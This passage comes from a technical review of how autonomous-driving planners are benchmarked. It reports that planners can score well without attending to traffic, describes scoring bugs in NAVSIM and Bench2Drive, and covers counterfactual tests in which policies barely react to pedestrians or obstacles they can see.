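| DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
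| Simple ego-status network | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| Constant velocity | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.7 |

Memories recover most of the score DrivoR loses without its cameras. The gain comes mainly from staying on the road and making progress, because even the version with neither cameras nor memories rarely causes a collision. Even with a single memory, DrivoR scores 89.8.

### Why a planner that can't see traffic rarely hits it

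Löwens and colleagues give three reasons, and the first resembles the copycat problem. The speed and acceleration at the start of each test come from a human driver who could see the traffic. Suppose that driver was approaching a stopped car at 10 meters per second and already slowing by 2.5 meters per second every second. A planner that continues this braking stops after 20 meters, when the four seconds end, without any information about the stopped car. In many of the scenes where MemoryDrivoR stopped at a red light or crosswalk, the human had already begun to brake, and the memory showed a place where stopping made sense.

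The test is also short, so a car has little time to meet anyone its driver had not already reacted to. MemoryDrivoR drives cautiously, especially where traffic is usually dense, and loses few points for it. Its progress is 4 points lower than that of DrivoR with cameras, which reduces its total score by about 1.7 points under the formula.

Cameras improve NAVSIM scores only a little in scenes with many other road users, where they should help most if a high score required reacting to traffic. DrivoR scores 2.7 points higher than MemoryDrivoR in scenes with a vehicle ahead and 0.9 points higher in scenes with cyclists. In 135 scenes with merging vehicles, MemoryDrivoR scores slightly higher.

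### Where the memories are not enough

The team repeated the comparison on other benchmarks. Each row below has its own scale, so the numbers are comparable only across a row.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIMv2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, successful routes (%) | 30.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
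| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 63.9 | 43.4 | 51.9 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes scenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

NAVSIMv2 adds reactive traffic and a second round of tests from artificial viewpoints, but planners that drive from memory still score almost as well as those that use cameras. Löwens and colleagues point out that the second round also starts from lawful positions with plausible speeds, so a planner's earlier mistakes have little chance to accumulate.

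Bench2Drive tests driving policies in closed loop on 220 CARLA routes, each built around a situation such as a pedestrian stepping out. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Every route starts with the car standing still, so the initial speed carries no information. On routes with pedestrians and cyclists, the driving score falls from 64.5 with cameras to 28.2 with memories. Yet MemoryDrivoR completes all five routes on which a car merges onto the highway, because it has learned to slow down before that kind of junction whether or not a car is coming.

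RealEngine offers the cleanest comparison, although it has only 14 scenes. The planner scores as well with memories as with cameras in open loop, but 16 points lower in closed loop on the same scenes. After the first step of closed loop, the speed reading reflects the planner's own decisions, so it no longer shows how a human driver reacted to the traffic. The gap widens when the simulator adds road users who were not in the recording, and most of that loss comes from the collision-related parts of the score. In those tests, the planner does even worse with memories than without them. Perhaps knowing the road makes it more likely to keep driving into traffic it can't see.

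Closed-loop testing alone does not make a benchmark demanding. HUGSIM's episodes last up to 56 seconds, but its nuScenes scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes. On those scenarios, MemoryDrivoR scores within about 4 points of DrivoR with cameras.

### Do planners with cameras ignore the traffic?

MemoryDrivoR's score is evidence about NAVSIM, but it doesn't settle whether DrivoR itself uses information about the traffic. The RealEngine results suggest that DrivoR does get something useful from its cameras. The team ran the networks trained for NAVSIM there without further training, and DrivoR's lead over MemoryDrivoR grew from 2.6 points on NAVSIM to almost 26 once the simulator added road users.

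A planner might also score well because it memorized the test locations during training, since training and test drives overlap. To check this, Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data of the camera-based DrivoR and tested it only there. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they did the same with two CARLA towns in Bench2Drive, its driving score barely changed (61.0 before, 61.2 after). Memorized locations are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's scores. Holding out a city does not make NAVSIM more demanding, because a planner in an unfamiliar city can still see the lanes and read its own speed.

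Showing that a particular planner neglects traffic requires a different experiment. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its learned planner with textbook planning methods, which received the objects UniAD had detected. On HUGSIM, the best textbook method raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. In one scene, UniAD's own planner drove into a car that UniAD had detected, while the textbook planner went around it. This is evidence that UniAD's planner neglects traffic, since the information was available and the planner did not act on it.

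NAVSIM scores can be a useful guide to closed-loop driving even if a planner can earn them without attending to traffic. Across eight planners with published results on both benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores. In a similar comparison of seven planners, the older error metric, which measures distance from the human driver's trajectory, had no reliable relation to closed-loop driving. Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress predicted the Bench2Drive score best (0.83). Collision avoidance predicted it much less well (0.45), partly because nearly all the planners avoid almost every collision in NAVSIM.

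The correlation was measured on planners that all had sensors, and it may not hold for a planner built differently. MemoryDrivoR, which can't see the traffic, scores 91.1 on NAVSIM against UniAD's 83.4, but 34.7 on Bench2Drive against UniAD's 45.8. A developer choosing between the two by NAVSIM score would pick MemoryDrivoR.

### Scores that reward the wrong behavior

Bench2Drive, which reports comfort and efficiency as well as a driving score, has scoring problems of its own. In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues examined the comfort score, which divides a drive into one-second segments and counts those without harsh movements. A stationary car passes every segment, but a moving car fails most of them because the code assumes the wrong sampling rate and compares degrees with limits given in radians. Across eight planners, the comfort score correlated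 at 0.97 with time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD, which stood still for almost half the time and had the lowest driving scores, had the highest comfort scores. When the team corrected the code and scored comfort by distance driven instead of time, the correlation fell to 0.06.

Efficiency does not count toward the driving score. It compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic at 20 checkpoints along the route, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. In Löwens and colleagues' results, DrivoR with neither cameras nor memories beat the version with cameras on efficiency (225.3 against 167.8) and comfort (86.9 against 36.5), but its driving score was 11.6. A car that sets off fast, crashes and then stands still could produce these scores.

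The closed-loop driving score can also mislead, because it can include driving that the planner did not do. Some planners output a path and leave the steering to Bench2Drive's standard controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this controller often discards the planner's steering and aims at the next point on the route instead. When they turned this off on a small, ten-route subset of the benchmark, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car with no sensor input that drove at a constant 5 meters per second toward the next route point scored 48.6 on those routes, nearly as much as the two camera-based planners scored under the standard settings.

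*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. In one software configuration of NAVSIM v2.2, a program that drives straight ahead as if the road were empty scored 79.6, higher than the recorded human drivers' 74.0.

Wei and colleagues traced this to two steps in the scoring. NAVSIM reconstructs the speeds along each path before simulating it. With certain versions of the numerical software, this calculation went wrong and sent the simulated car kilometers off the road. NAVSIM v2 also excuses a planner from a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene, which is reasonable if, for example, the human had to cross a line to pass a parked truck. But the same faulty calculation also sent the human path off the road, so nearly every planner was excused from staying on the road and in its lane. When the team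 bypassed the calculation, the human drivers scored 88.9 and the program that ignores traffic scored 13.3.

This fault is unlikely to explain MemoryDrivoR's result. NAVSIMv1 does not include the rule that excuses planners, and the constant-velocity car comes last, as it should, in Löwens and colleagues' tables for both versions. The number of other published scores affected by the fault is unknown because researchers rarely report their numerical libraries.

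## What do driving policies do when single objects in a simulated scene are changed?

A policy can score well on a benchmark by following rules that work only in the kinds of scene it contains. Changing one object at a time can expose such rules, but erasing an object from a camera image can leave a smear that also affects the plan. PlanT 2.0, the planner that used its own heading as a cue that the road was clear, doesn't use camera images, so its designers could change its input more precisely.

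### A planner that receives a list of objects

PlanT 2.0 gets a list of objects directly from the CARLA simulator, with each object's class, speed, and a box giving its position, size and orientation. The network converts each object into a token and adds one token each for the route, the speed limit and a small road map. A transformer, a network in which each token can draw information from all the others, then combines them. The model outputs 20 points along a path, which are used for steering, and eight future positions over two seconds, whose spacing sets the speed.

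A tester removes a traffic cone by deleting one entry from the input. The rest stays the same, so any change in the plan is due to the cone. The objects' positions are also exact, so a bad plan can't result from failing to detect something.

The list leaves out a lot, however. PlanT 2.0 can't pick up a shortcut from brake lights, paint or weather, because it receives none of them. Its designers also chose to list pedestrians only while they are moving, static objects only if they belong to a construction site, and traffic lights only when they are red or yellow and apply to the ego vehicle. A planner that never receives another lane's red light can't wrongly brake for it, so the designers have already done some of the sorting that a camera-based policy would have to learn. Some omissions also cause crashes. On fenced rural roads, the expert leaves less room for oncoming traffic, but PlanT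 2.0 doesn't receive the fences and repeatedly hits them.

### What the planner did

The planner learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, the rule-based program that served as its expert. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with the expert's 97.0. Gerstenecker and colleagues then altered individual scenes by hand and searched the expert's demonstrations for the cause of each of the planner's odd responses.

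| Change to the scene | Planner's response | Regularity in the expert's data |
|---|---|---|
| Construction site moved to the opposite lane, or to the right of the ego lane | Swerves as if the site were still in its way | Construction sites vary little and call for the same swerve |
| Cones removed, warning sign left in place | Does not avoid the sign | Cones stand behind every warning sign |
| Ego vehicle moved closer to the site | Plans a lane change that runs into the site | The expert's lane changes all have much the same shape |
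| Ego vehicle rotated by 10 to 15 degrees, with traffic oncoming | Planned speed jumps to normal driving | The expert turns out only when the oncoming lane is free |
| Ego vehicle moved to within 6 meters of a parked car that is about to pull out | Plans to drive at 36 km/h | The parked car never pulls out this late |
| Speed limit raised from 50 to 120 km/h near a crossing pedestrian | Plans to stop closer to the pedestrian | Higher limits go with higher speeds and longer braking distances |

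The construction site gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The planner had the exact coordinates of every cone and sign, which was enough information to tell whether the lane was blocked. But it treated the cones as a signal to swerve and made little use of their positions.

The jump in speed after rotation appeared in all four obstacle scenarios tested. The training data included copies of scenes with the ego vehicle slightly shifted and rotated, which weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

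A shortcut can create the situation in which it fails, as the parked-car scenario shows. In CARLA, the ego vehicle's speed determines when the parked car pulls out. The arrangement of parked cars in this scenario is unique, so the planner learns to recognize it and brakes before the car moves. Braking early delays the trigger, so the ego vehicle gets closer to the still-parked car than the expert did. The planner has no example of a car pulling out at that distance, so it plans to drive on, and the two cars collide.

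The response to the speed limit may be a side effect of avoiding a different shortcut. PlanT 2.0 doesn't receive its own speed as an input, because adding it made driving worse in preliminary experiments, which the team attributes to causal confusion. Without that input, the planner seems to infer its speed from the limit, which can be a worse substitute. If the car is already moving slowly on a road with a high limit, the planner might then speed up to match the braking pattern it has learned.

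These tests compare single plans for a few altered scenes, and the 6-meter threshold comes from one scene. They show that the shortcuts exist but not how often they cause crashes. Bench2Drive is not very sensitive to such faults. A version of PlanT 2.0 without the road map scored 93.3 on it, no worse than the full planner, probably because a planner can often solve CARLA's scenarios without knowing its surroundings.

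The team studied a simulated world with perfect perception, and it acknowledges that some failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to this expert. It still expects most of the findings to carry over to sensor-based policies in CARLA, because the causes lie mainly in the data and the expert.

### Steering toward the next route point

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) had already traced a shortcut in sensor-based CARLA policies to a regularity in the expert's driving. The best policies that learn only from recordings finished most of their 1.5-kilometer routes, even though such policies should drift off course over that distance. All of them received target points, which are map positions in the middle of the lane, about 30 meters apart on average.

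The team trained two versions of TransFuser, a policy that uses a camera and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances). One received the next target point, and the other received only a command such as "turn right". The version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them. The version with commands completed 56% and left the route 0.86 times per kilometer. When the team then forced the car out of its lane, the planned path bent toward the nearest target point.

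The expert's path always runs through the target points, so a policy that heads for the next one matches the demonstrations. This brings the car back to the middle of its lane when the point is close, but makes it cut the corner and enter the oncoming lane when the point lies beyond a bend. In one such case, TransFuser estimated the road layout quite accurately, but its planned path did not follow the road.

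TransFuser averaged its grid of scene features into a single summary before planning, which discarded the features' positions. Jaeger and colleagues replaced this step with a transformer with access to each part of the grid, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometer. They also added images from a second camera that they shifted and rotated at random during recording, and paired each image with a path corrected to match. Collisions then fell to 0.10 per kilometer.

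The improved policy, TransFuser++, still used the shortcut. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) reported in *LEAD* that a later version steered aggressively toward a target point in the next lane despite traffic or obstacles, even in clear weather on open roads. They attribute this to using a single point, which doesn't specify a maneuver such as a lane change, and to feeding its coordinates into the network late, in a small final component where they could outweigh the information about the scene.

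The team removed that component and supplied the target point alongside the scene features. This raised the score on Longest6 v2, a set of 36 longer CARLA routes, from 34.1 to 40.7. Supplying the previous, current and next points raised it to 42.1. As the shortcut weakened, the car strayed from its route more often, because it no longer steered back toward the next point. That correction had hidden how poorly the policy otherwise recovered after leaving the route.

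### Slowing down by averaging possible futures

Jaeger and colleagues also traced TransFuser's intermediate speeds to the form of its output. TransFuser learned from their expert, which chose among four speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h), but it drove at every speed in between. It predicted a single set of future positions, called waypoints, whose spacing determined its speed. When the expert had sometimes gone and sometimes stopped in similar scenes, TransFuser's waypoints gave an intermediate speed. For example, it slowed down at a green light that might turn red.

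In the replacement, the network predicts a path without timing and separately assigns a probability to each of the four speeds. If it gives 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to 0 km/h, the controller drives at the weighted average, 17.4 km/h. Always choosing the most likely speed led to 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometer, compared with 0.83 for the weighted average and 0.70 for the original waypoints. Averaging between speeds therefore helped avoid collisions, and the replacement still does this, with probabilities that show how uncertain the network is.

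Unlike target-point following, this slowing doesn't depend on a misleading cue. It may well be a response to the traffic light or a nearby cyclist. But a tester can't conclude from it that the policy has predicted a hazard, because uncertainty alone produces the same speed.

TransFuser++ scored 69 on the original Longest6 benchmark, 11 points above the best earlier policies. Removing shortcuts doesn't account for all of this gain. In step-by-step tests in other towns, the new transformer, the shifted images and the new output raised the score from 39 to 50. A longer training schedule and three times as much data then raised it to 60.

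### Changing the scene in closed loop

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a later paper by the designers of PlanT 2.0, tests similar changes in closed loop and on policies with sensors. It uses 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one is a standard situation and the other contains one of 17 classes of change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. An extended version of the rule-based expert succeeded on 95% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

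The shortcut with the cones also appeared in closed loop. When the cones were removed and the warning sign was left in place, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0. The score is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, so it is zero if no route succeeds. PlanT 2.0 also swerved for a construction site in an adjacent lane and for a mailbox on the center line, neither of which blocked its path.

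TransFuser++ relied on a different cue, the warning sign. When the team removed the sign, its score fell from 33 to 0. This is weaker evidence than the PlanT 2.0 result, because TransFuser++ already failed most of these routes with the sign in place. After the same change, the score of SimLingo, a vision-language-action model with a single front camera, fell only from 76 to 56. All three policies learned from versions of PDM-Lite, so the same regularity, that signs and cones appear together, can produce different shortcuts in different networks.

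The table shows scores on the changed routes for the four policies that did well on the standard ones, with the relative change from the standard routes in brackets. HiP-AD plans from six cameras.

| Kind of change | PlanT 2.0 | TransFuser++ | SimLingo | HiP-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects added | 83 (−14%) | 94 (−2%) | 87 (−6%) | 82 (+4%) |
| Unfamiliar reason to slow or stop | 87 (−6%) | 77 (−8%) | 71 (−9%) | 71 (−6%) |
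| Unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | 36 (−44%) | 40 (−31%) | 46 (−32%) | 41 (−27%) |
| Maneuver rarely or never demonstrated | 37 (−60%) | 47 (−44%) | 31 (−64%) | 43 (−47%) |

PlanT 2.0 overreacts to harmless objects more than the policies with sensors do, so its results probably overstate how much other policies overreact. All four policies have much more trouble with obstacles that look unfamiliar. In one test, TransFuser++ drove into an object that its detector had not marked, even though the object was plainly visible in its LiDAR data.

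The large losses in the bottom row don't all indicate shortcuts. When a wall blocks the road, the correct response is to wait 60 seconds until it disappears, and the comparison route has no obstacle. A policy that hits the wall may never have learned to wait. Changes within a construction site are better evidence of reliance on a cue, because the standard route already requires the same maneuver. But the 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each class has only about six, and a particular change, such as removing the sign, has fewer.

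Scoring can also distort a result. With snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's stop violations rose from 6% to 33% of routes. SimLingo still recognized the signs, but it stopped too far from the line, and CARLA counted these stops as violations.

Fail2Drive's results support the claim in PlanT 2.0 about the role of uniform construction sites. They don't show whether camera-based policies share the other two shortcuts, because Fail2Drive has no class for a rotated ego vehicle or for a parked car that pulls out late.

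### Changing the expert

If a rigid expert causes shortcuts, a different expert should reduce them. Nguyen and colleagues revised the expert PDM-Lite, which originally braked for road users that the learning policy's sensors can't detect. For example, a recording might show the car braking for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and a network can then only connect the braking with something visible, such as the van. The revised expert ignores road users outside the camera's view, drives more slowly in poor visibility and keeps larger margins. With the same network and amount of data, the learned policy's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the revised expert drove no better than the original. On Bench2Drive, the score rose by only 1.4 points.

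When PDM-Lite predicts a collision with moving traffic, it usually brakes fully along a fixed path. The expert in *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) can also shift the path sideways by up to 3 meters, and it checks each option in a short simulation. The team let SimLingo drive, collected about 51,000 samples around its failures and other critical moments, and retrained it on the new expert's corrections. SimLingo's success rate rose from 55% to 66% on the changed Fail2Drive routes and stayed at about 80% on the standard routes.

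In one scene, the original SimLingo steered left of a construction site, toward oncoming traffic, although the right side was free. In its training data, construction sites were mostly on the right side of the road. The retrained policy steered right. The expert's new options may explain the change, but the retraining also added many near-collisions, so Fail2Drive can't isolate the effect of the new options.

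After the retraining, SimLingo's combined score on routes with harmless objects fell from 87 to 81. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it had become too cautious near oddly placed construction sites. It now stopped more reliably for a blocked road but reacted more to things it should ignore. A single average over the changed routes would hide these opposite changes.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, argue instead that recorded driving is too noisy. Drivers wander from the middle of the lane for reasons the data don't explain, and a network may associate these movements with irrelevant features of the scene. They therefore replaced points on the recorded path with nearby points on the lane's center line. Both diagnoses could be right, since an expert can vary too little in the situations it handles and still steer with unexplained noise.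 But Huang and colleagues support theirs mainly with a Bench2Drive score of 78.1, which doesn't show what their policy relies on.

### An obstacle that the policy detects but does not stop for

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested Alpamayo-1.5, a camera-based vision-language-action model that was not developed for CARLA and that writes out its reasoning before it plans. They ran it without further training on pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it.

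A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the policy's internal visual features whether the obstacle was present, so the information was available to the planner and the failure was not one of detection. The team also rotated a stopped vehicle 8 meters ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of facing along it. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters. However, most plans at that range already brought the car nearly to a halt, so there was little room for a larger change.

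These were single plans, so the team also tested whether the policy would avoid the obstacle when it could react while approaching. These closed-loop tests used reconstructions of real drives. The stricter of the two used a car already in the recording, so inserting a car could not have caused the failures. The car ahead kept driving in one version and stopped in the other. In the 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a crash, the policy hit the stopped car 13 times and never hit the moving car. It did slow down by about 2 meters per second, but not enough to prevent those crashes.

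To find out what the plan depended on instead, the team withheld one input at a time on recordings of real driving. Removing the car's own recent motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. In 273 real scenes, the planned distance also correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the nearest object ahead (0.01). These correlations are weaker evidence than the paired scenes, because most of the objects were cars parked at the curb and none required braking, so a good driver could show the same pattern.

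Alpamayo-1.5 turns random noise into a path in many small steps. At each step, the team added a push toward stopping before the obstacle, using the obstacle's exact position and leaving the network's weights unchanged. The share of planned paths that hit the CARLA obstacles fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the remaining failures in those scenes were all at 8 meters, where there was too little room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes, no collisions remained. The network could therefore produce a safe stop, but a stopped car in view was often not enough to trigger one.

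## Does erasing a pedestrian from a real camera image change the planned path?

Alpamayo-1.5 learned mostly from real driving, so its failure to stop for obstacles in CARLA might be partly due to the simulator's graphics. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem with the Check-Up, which edits real camera frames and compares the paths a policy plans before and after each edit. They applied it to six published policies. Three are planners trained on the recordings behind NAVSIM (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2), and three are vision-language-action models (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5).

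### Three versions of one frame

The procedure works as follows:

1. The program takes a frame with a pedestrian near the car's path and finds that person in the image by projecting the dataset's 3D box into the camera view.
2. One network marks the pedestrian's pixels, and another fills the area with plausible background. DiffusionDriveV2 also uses LiDAR, so for that policy the program deletes the laser points inside the box.
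3. The program makes a second copy of the original frame that looks like night. It darkens the image, weakens the colors, and adds a blue tint and noise, but leaves the pedestrian in place.
4. An independent object detector searches all three versions for the pedestrian.
5. The policy plans a path for each version, with the same speed and other inputs.

The detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the erased ones and 89.9% of the re-lit ones, so erasing usually worked and re-lighting usually left the person recognizable. The program edits only the front image, but some of the policies use several cameras, so the team kept only frames in which no other camera showed the pedestrian.

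### Comparing the plans

Two numbers summarize the three plans:

F = average over time of ‖X_original(t) − X_erased(t)‖

I = average over time of ‖X_original(t) − X_re-lit(t)‖

X(t) is the car's planned position at time t, and the average covers 2.5 seconds. F measures how far the plan moves when the pedestrian is erased, and I measures how far it moves when the lighting changes. The ratio of the average F to the average I should be well above 1.

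Suppose a car is traveling at 4 meters per second and a pedestrian stands in its path, 10 meters ahead. With the pedestrian erased, the policy plans to hold its speed and travel 10 meters in 2.5 seconds. With the pedestrian visible, it plans to brake at 1.2 meters per second squared and travel 6.25 meters in the same time. The plans end 3.75 meters apart, and the average gap between them, F, is about 1.3 meters. In the re-lit image, the policy plans to brake slightly less, at 0.96 meters per second squared, so I is about 0.26 meters and the ratio F/I is 5.

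A worse policy plans to keep driving at 4 meters per second when the pedestrian is in the image. It plans 4.08 meters per second when the pedestrian is erased and 4.4 when the image is dark. Erasing the pedestrian changes the planned path by F = 0.1 meters, darkening the image changes it by I = 0.5 meters, and the ratio F/I is 0.2.

Because F doesn't show whether a change helped, Yang and colleagues also calculate the plan's average clearance from the pedestrian's recorded path. They count a response as avoidance if F is at least 0.5 meters, the clearance grows by at least 0.5 meters, and, wherever they have a re-lit plan, F exceeds I. This standard is easy to meet. When the pedestrian is straight ahead, as in the example, steady braking at about 0.5 meters per second squared is enough.

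### What the six policies did

On 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore, F exceeded I in only 4% to 23% of scenes, depending on the policy. These low percentages overstate the problem because the recorded car is stationary in most of the scenes. The right plan is then usually to stay stopped with or without the pedestrian, so a perfect policy would have an F of zero.

To get more cases in which a policy should react, the team also set the speed input to 4 or 8 meters per second. They then selected the cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian came within a meter of that person's position. Of 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed, 787 met this criterion, and the policy avoided the pedestrian in 15 of them (1.9%). For every policy, the median planned distance changed by at most 8 centimeters.

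The table shows results from a separate set of nuScenes frames. The collision columns give the share of plans that hit the pedestrian when the speed input was 8 meters per second.

| Policy | Ratio of F to I | Planned distance relative to human | Collisions, pedestrian visible (%) | Collisions, pedestrian erased (%) | Speed change in re-lit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | 0.50 | 7.6 | 9.2 | +37% |
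| LTF | 0.23 | 0.79 | 9.9 | 10.7 | +12% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 6.1 | −8% |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | 2.19 | 40.5 | 36.6 | +16% |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | 1.01 | 32.1 | 29.8 | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 11.2 | 11.2 | −2% |

Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to any policy's collision rate. DiffusionDrive rarely hits anyone, but it plans only half the distance a human drives, so its path often ends before reaching the pedestrian.

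Erasing the pedestrian substantially moved 121 plans in the Singapore scenes at the recorded speed. With the pedestrian visible, the plan had passed farther from the pedestrian in 43 of these cases and closer in 42. The split is this even largely because of SimLingo, whose plans moved away from the pedestrian in 13 cases and toward the pedestrian in 32. The other five policies together had roughly 30 moves away and roughly 10 toward.

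### Which of these results hold up

Because the clearance measure averages distance, it can count a correct stop as a move toward the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian in the example is still 10 meters ahead, but the car travels at 8 meters per second instead. A plan that ignores the pedestrian drives through that spot and ends 10 meters beyond it, at an average distance of 5 meters. A plan that brakes firmly and stops 2 meters short has an average distance of only 4.1 meters, because the car stays close to the pedestrian.

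The 1.9% figure may be too low for this reason. SimLingo's 32 moves toward pedestrians are also doubtful, because its planned paths are so long that many probably run past the person. But the planned distances and collision rates don't depend on average clearance, and they also change little when the pedestrian is erased. On the nuScenes frames, seeing the pedestrian turned a collision into a miss 21 times for SimLingo and a miss into a collision 30 times, a difference that could be chance. SimLingo gained no measurable protection from seeing the pedestrian, but the evidence that it moves toward pedestrians is weak. It also learned to drive only in CARLA, so real images are a distribution shift for it.

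The invented speeds are another problem because AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5 receive several past frames, which can show a stationary car when the speed input is that of a moving one. At the recorded speeds, only 53 cases needed a reaction, and one counted as avoidance, which is the same rate but from a small sample. Such cases are hard to find because human drivers rarely get into them. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

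Traces of the editing can't explain the weak responses, because they would mostly make F larger. When Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, the plans moved 5% to 17% as much as when they removed a pedestrian. An incompletely erased pedestrian could make F smaller, but the ratios were still only 0.30 to 0.64 on the edits that passed the detector check.

A ratio below 1 is weaker evidence that a policy neglects pedestrians, because re-lighting an image changes every pixel while erasing a pedestrian changes a small patch, and a careful driver might well slow down in the dark. But DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned to drive faster in the dark images, which caution can't justify.

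Even allowing for these objections, the open-loop tests show that a pedestrian in the way typically changes these policies' plans very little, and that darkening the image makes three of the policies plan to drive faster.

### From Boston to Singapore

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis made in one place holds in another. They used 88 nuScenes frames from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to make seven predictions, which they finalized before testing them on 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The test covers five policies because Alpamayo-1.5 replaced an older model after the team had finalized the predictions.

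Four predictions held. Lighting still changed every policy's plan more than the pedestrian did, and SimLingo still had the most collisions. The ranking of policies by planned distance hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90). The fourth prediction concerned steadiness, which is how little a plan changes when a pedestrian who required no reaction disappears. The steadiness ranking had a correlation of 0.60, just enough for the prediction to hold. This is weak support, because a random ordering of five policies would do that well about one time in six.

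The exact values did not transfer well to Singapore, where only 60% stayed within the range estimated from Boston. The prediction that every policy's response to hazards would stay negligible also failed, because the Singapore estimates for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were too uncertain to rule out a larger response. The team estimates that a few dozen frames are enough to establish how far most of the policies plan to drive, but that establishing whether a policy responds to hazards takes hundreds. Both the city and the side of the road changed, so the test can't separate their effects.

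### Letting the policy react as it approaches

An open-loop test can't show whether a policy would have braked a moment later. Cercola and colleagues therefore placed a stationary car 40 meters ahead in 24 reconstructions of real drives and let Alpamayo-1.5 replan as it approached. The share of drives with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five. Stopping would have required braking at no more than 1.4 meters per second squared at the critical moments. Repeating the unedited drives produced no comparable change, so random variation probably doesn't explain the increase.

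Closed-loop reconstructions have artifacts too. *RECAST* (2026) tested one planner, GTRS-Dense, with several methods of drawing the other vehicles and got different outcomes, although the vehicles' positions came from the same source. An inserted car might therefore cause a collision partly because it looks wrong, so the stricter test by Cercola and colleagues, in which a car already in the recording stops, is better evidence than the inserted-car test.

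### Adding an obstacle to a real image

Adding an obstacle lets a tester choose scenes in which the car was already moving, so the tester doesn't have to invent a speed. But convincing insertions are harder to make than removals. In *TrafficImag* (2026), the best image editor succeeded in 90.0% of vehicle removals and 76.7% of insertions, because an added vehicle also needs the right lane, heading, size and contact with the ground. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that such edits can fail silently, for example by changing the road layout, so two people inspected each of its edited images.

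*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) instead rendered 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real scenes. It placed each object where the car's front bumper would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later and drew it in every relevant camera view and past frame. An independent detector found the object in 99.3% of the front images. The paper then scored the plans from the original and edited images against the object. The difference between the two scores is how many more plans were safe because the policy could see the object.

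The table shows this gain in percentage points for objects 2 seconds ahead. At 20 km/h, stopping in that distance takes only moderate braking, about 1.4 meters per second squared. DriveWAM and SimWAM are world-action models, which build on networks that generate video.

| Policy | Source of scenes | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | +0.96 | +3.26 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | +0.40 | +1.89 |
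| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | +2.08 | +5.61 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | +0.71 | +2.26 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA recordings | +35.69 | +25.65 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA recordings | +15.89 | +25.17 |

Alpamayo 1.5 does respond here, which is unexpected given the Check-Up. These scenes match its training data more closely and show the obstacle in all its cameras. Still, 62% of its plans for the standing pedestrian were unsafe. AutoVLA hardly reacted in either test. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 34.9% of its plans moved by less than 5 centimeters on average.

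For ReCogDrive, the team tested whether the artificial look of the objects caused its failures. They took 308 unedited images with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 meters ahead and changed only the speed input, so that the car would hit the vehicle within 2 seconds. ReCogDrive uses a single frame, so the new speed didn't contradict its visual input. An imitation-trained version planned safely in only 6.8% of these tests.

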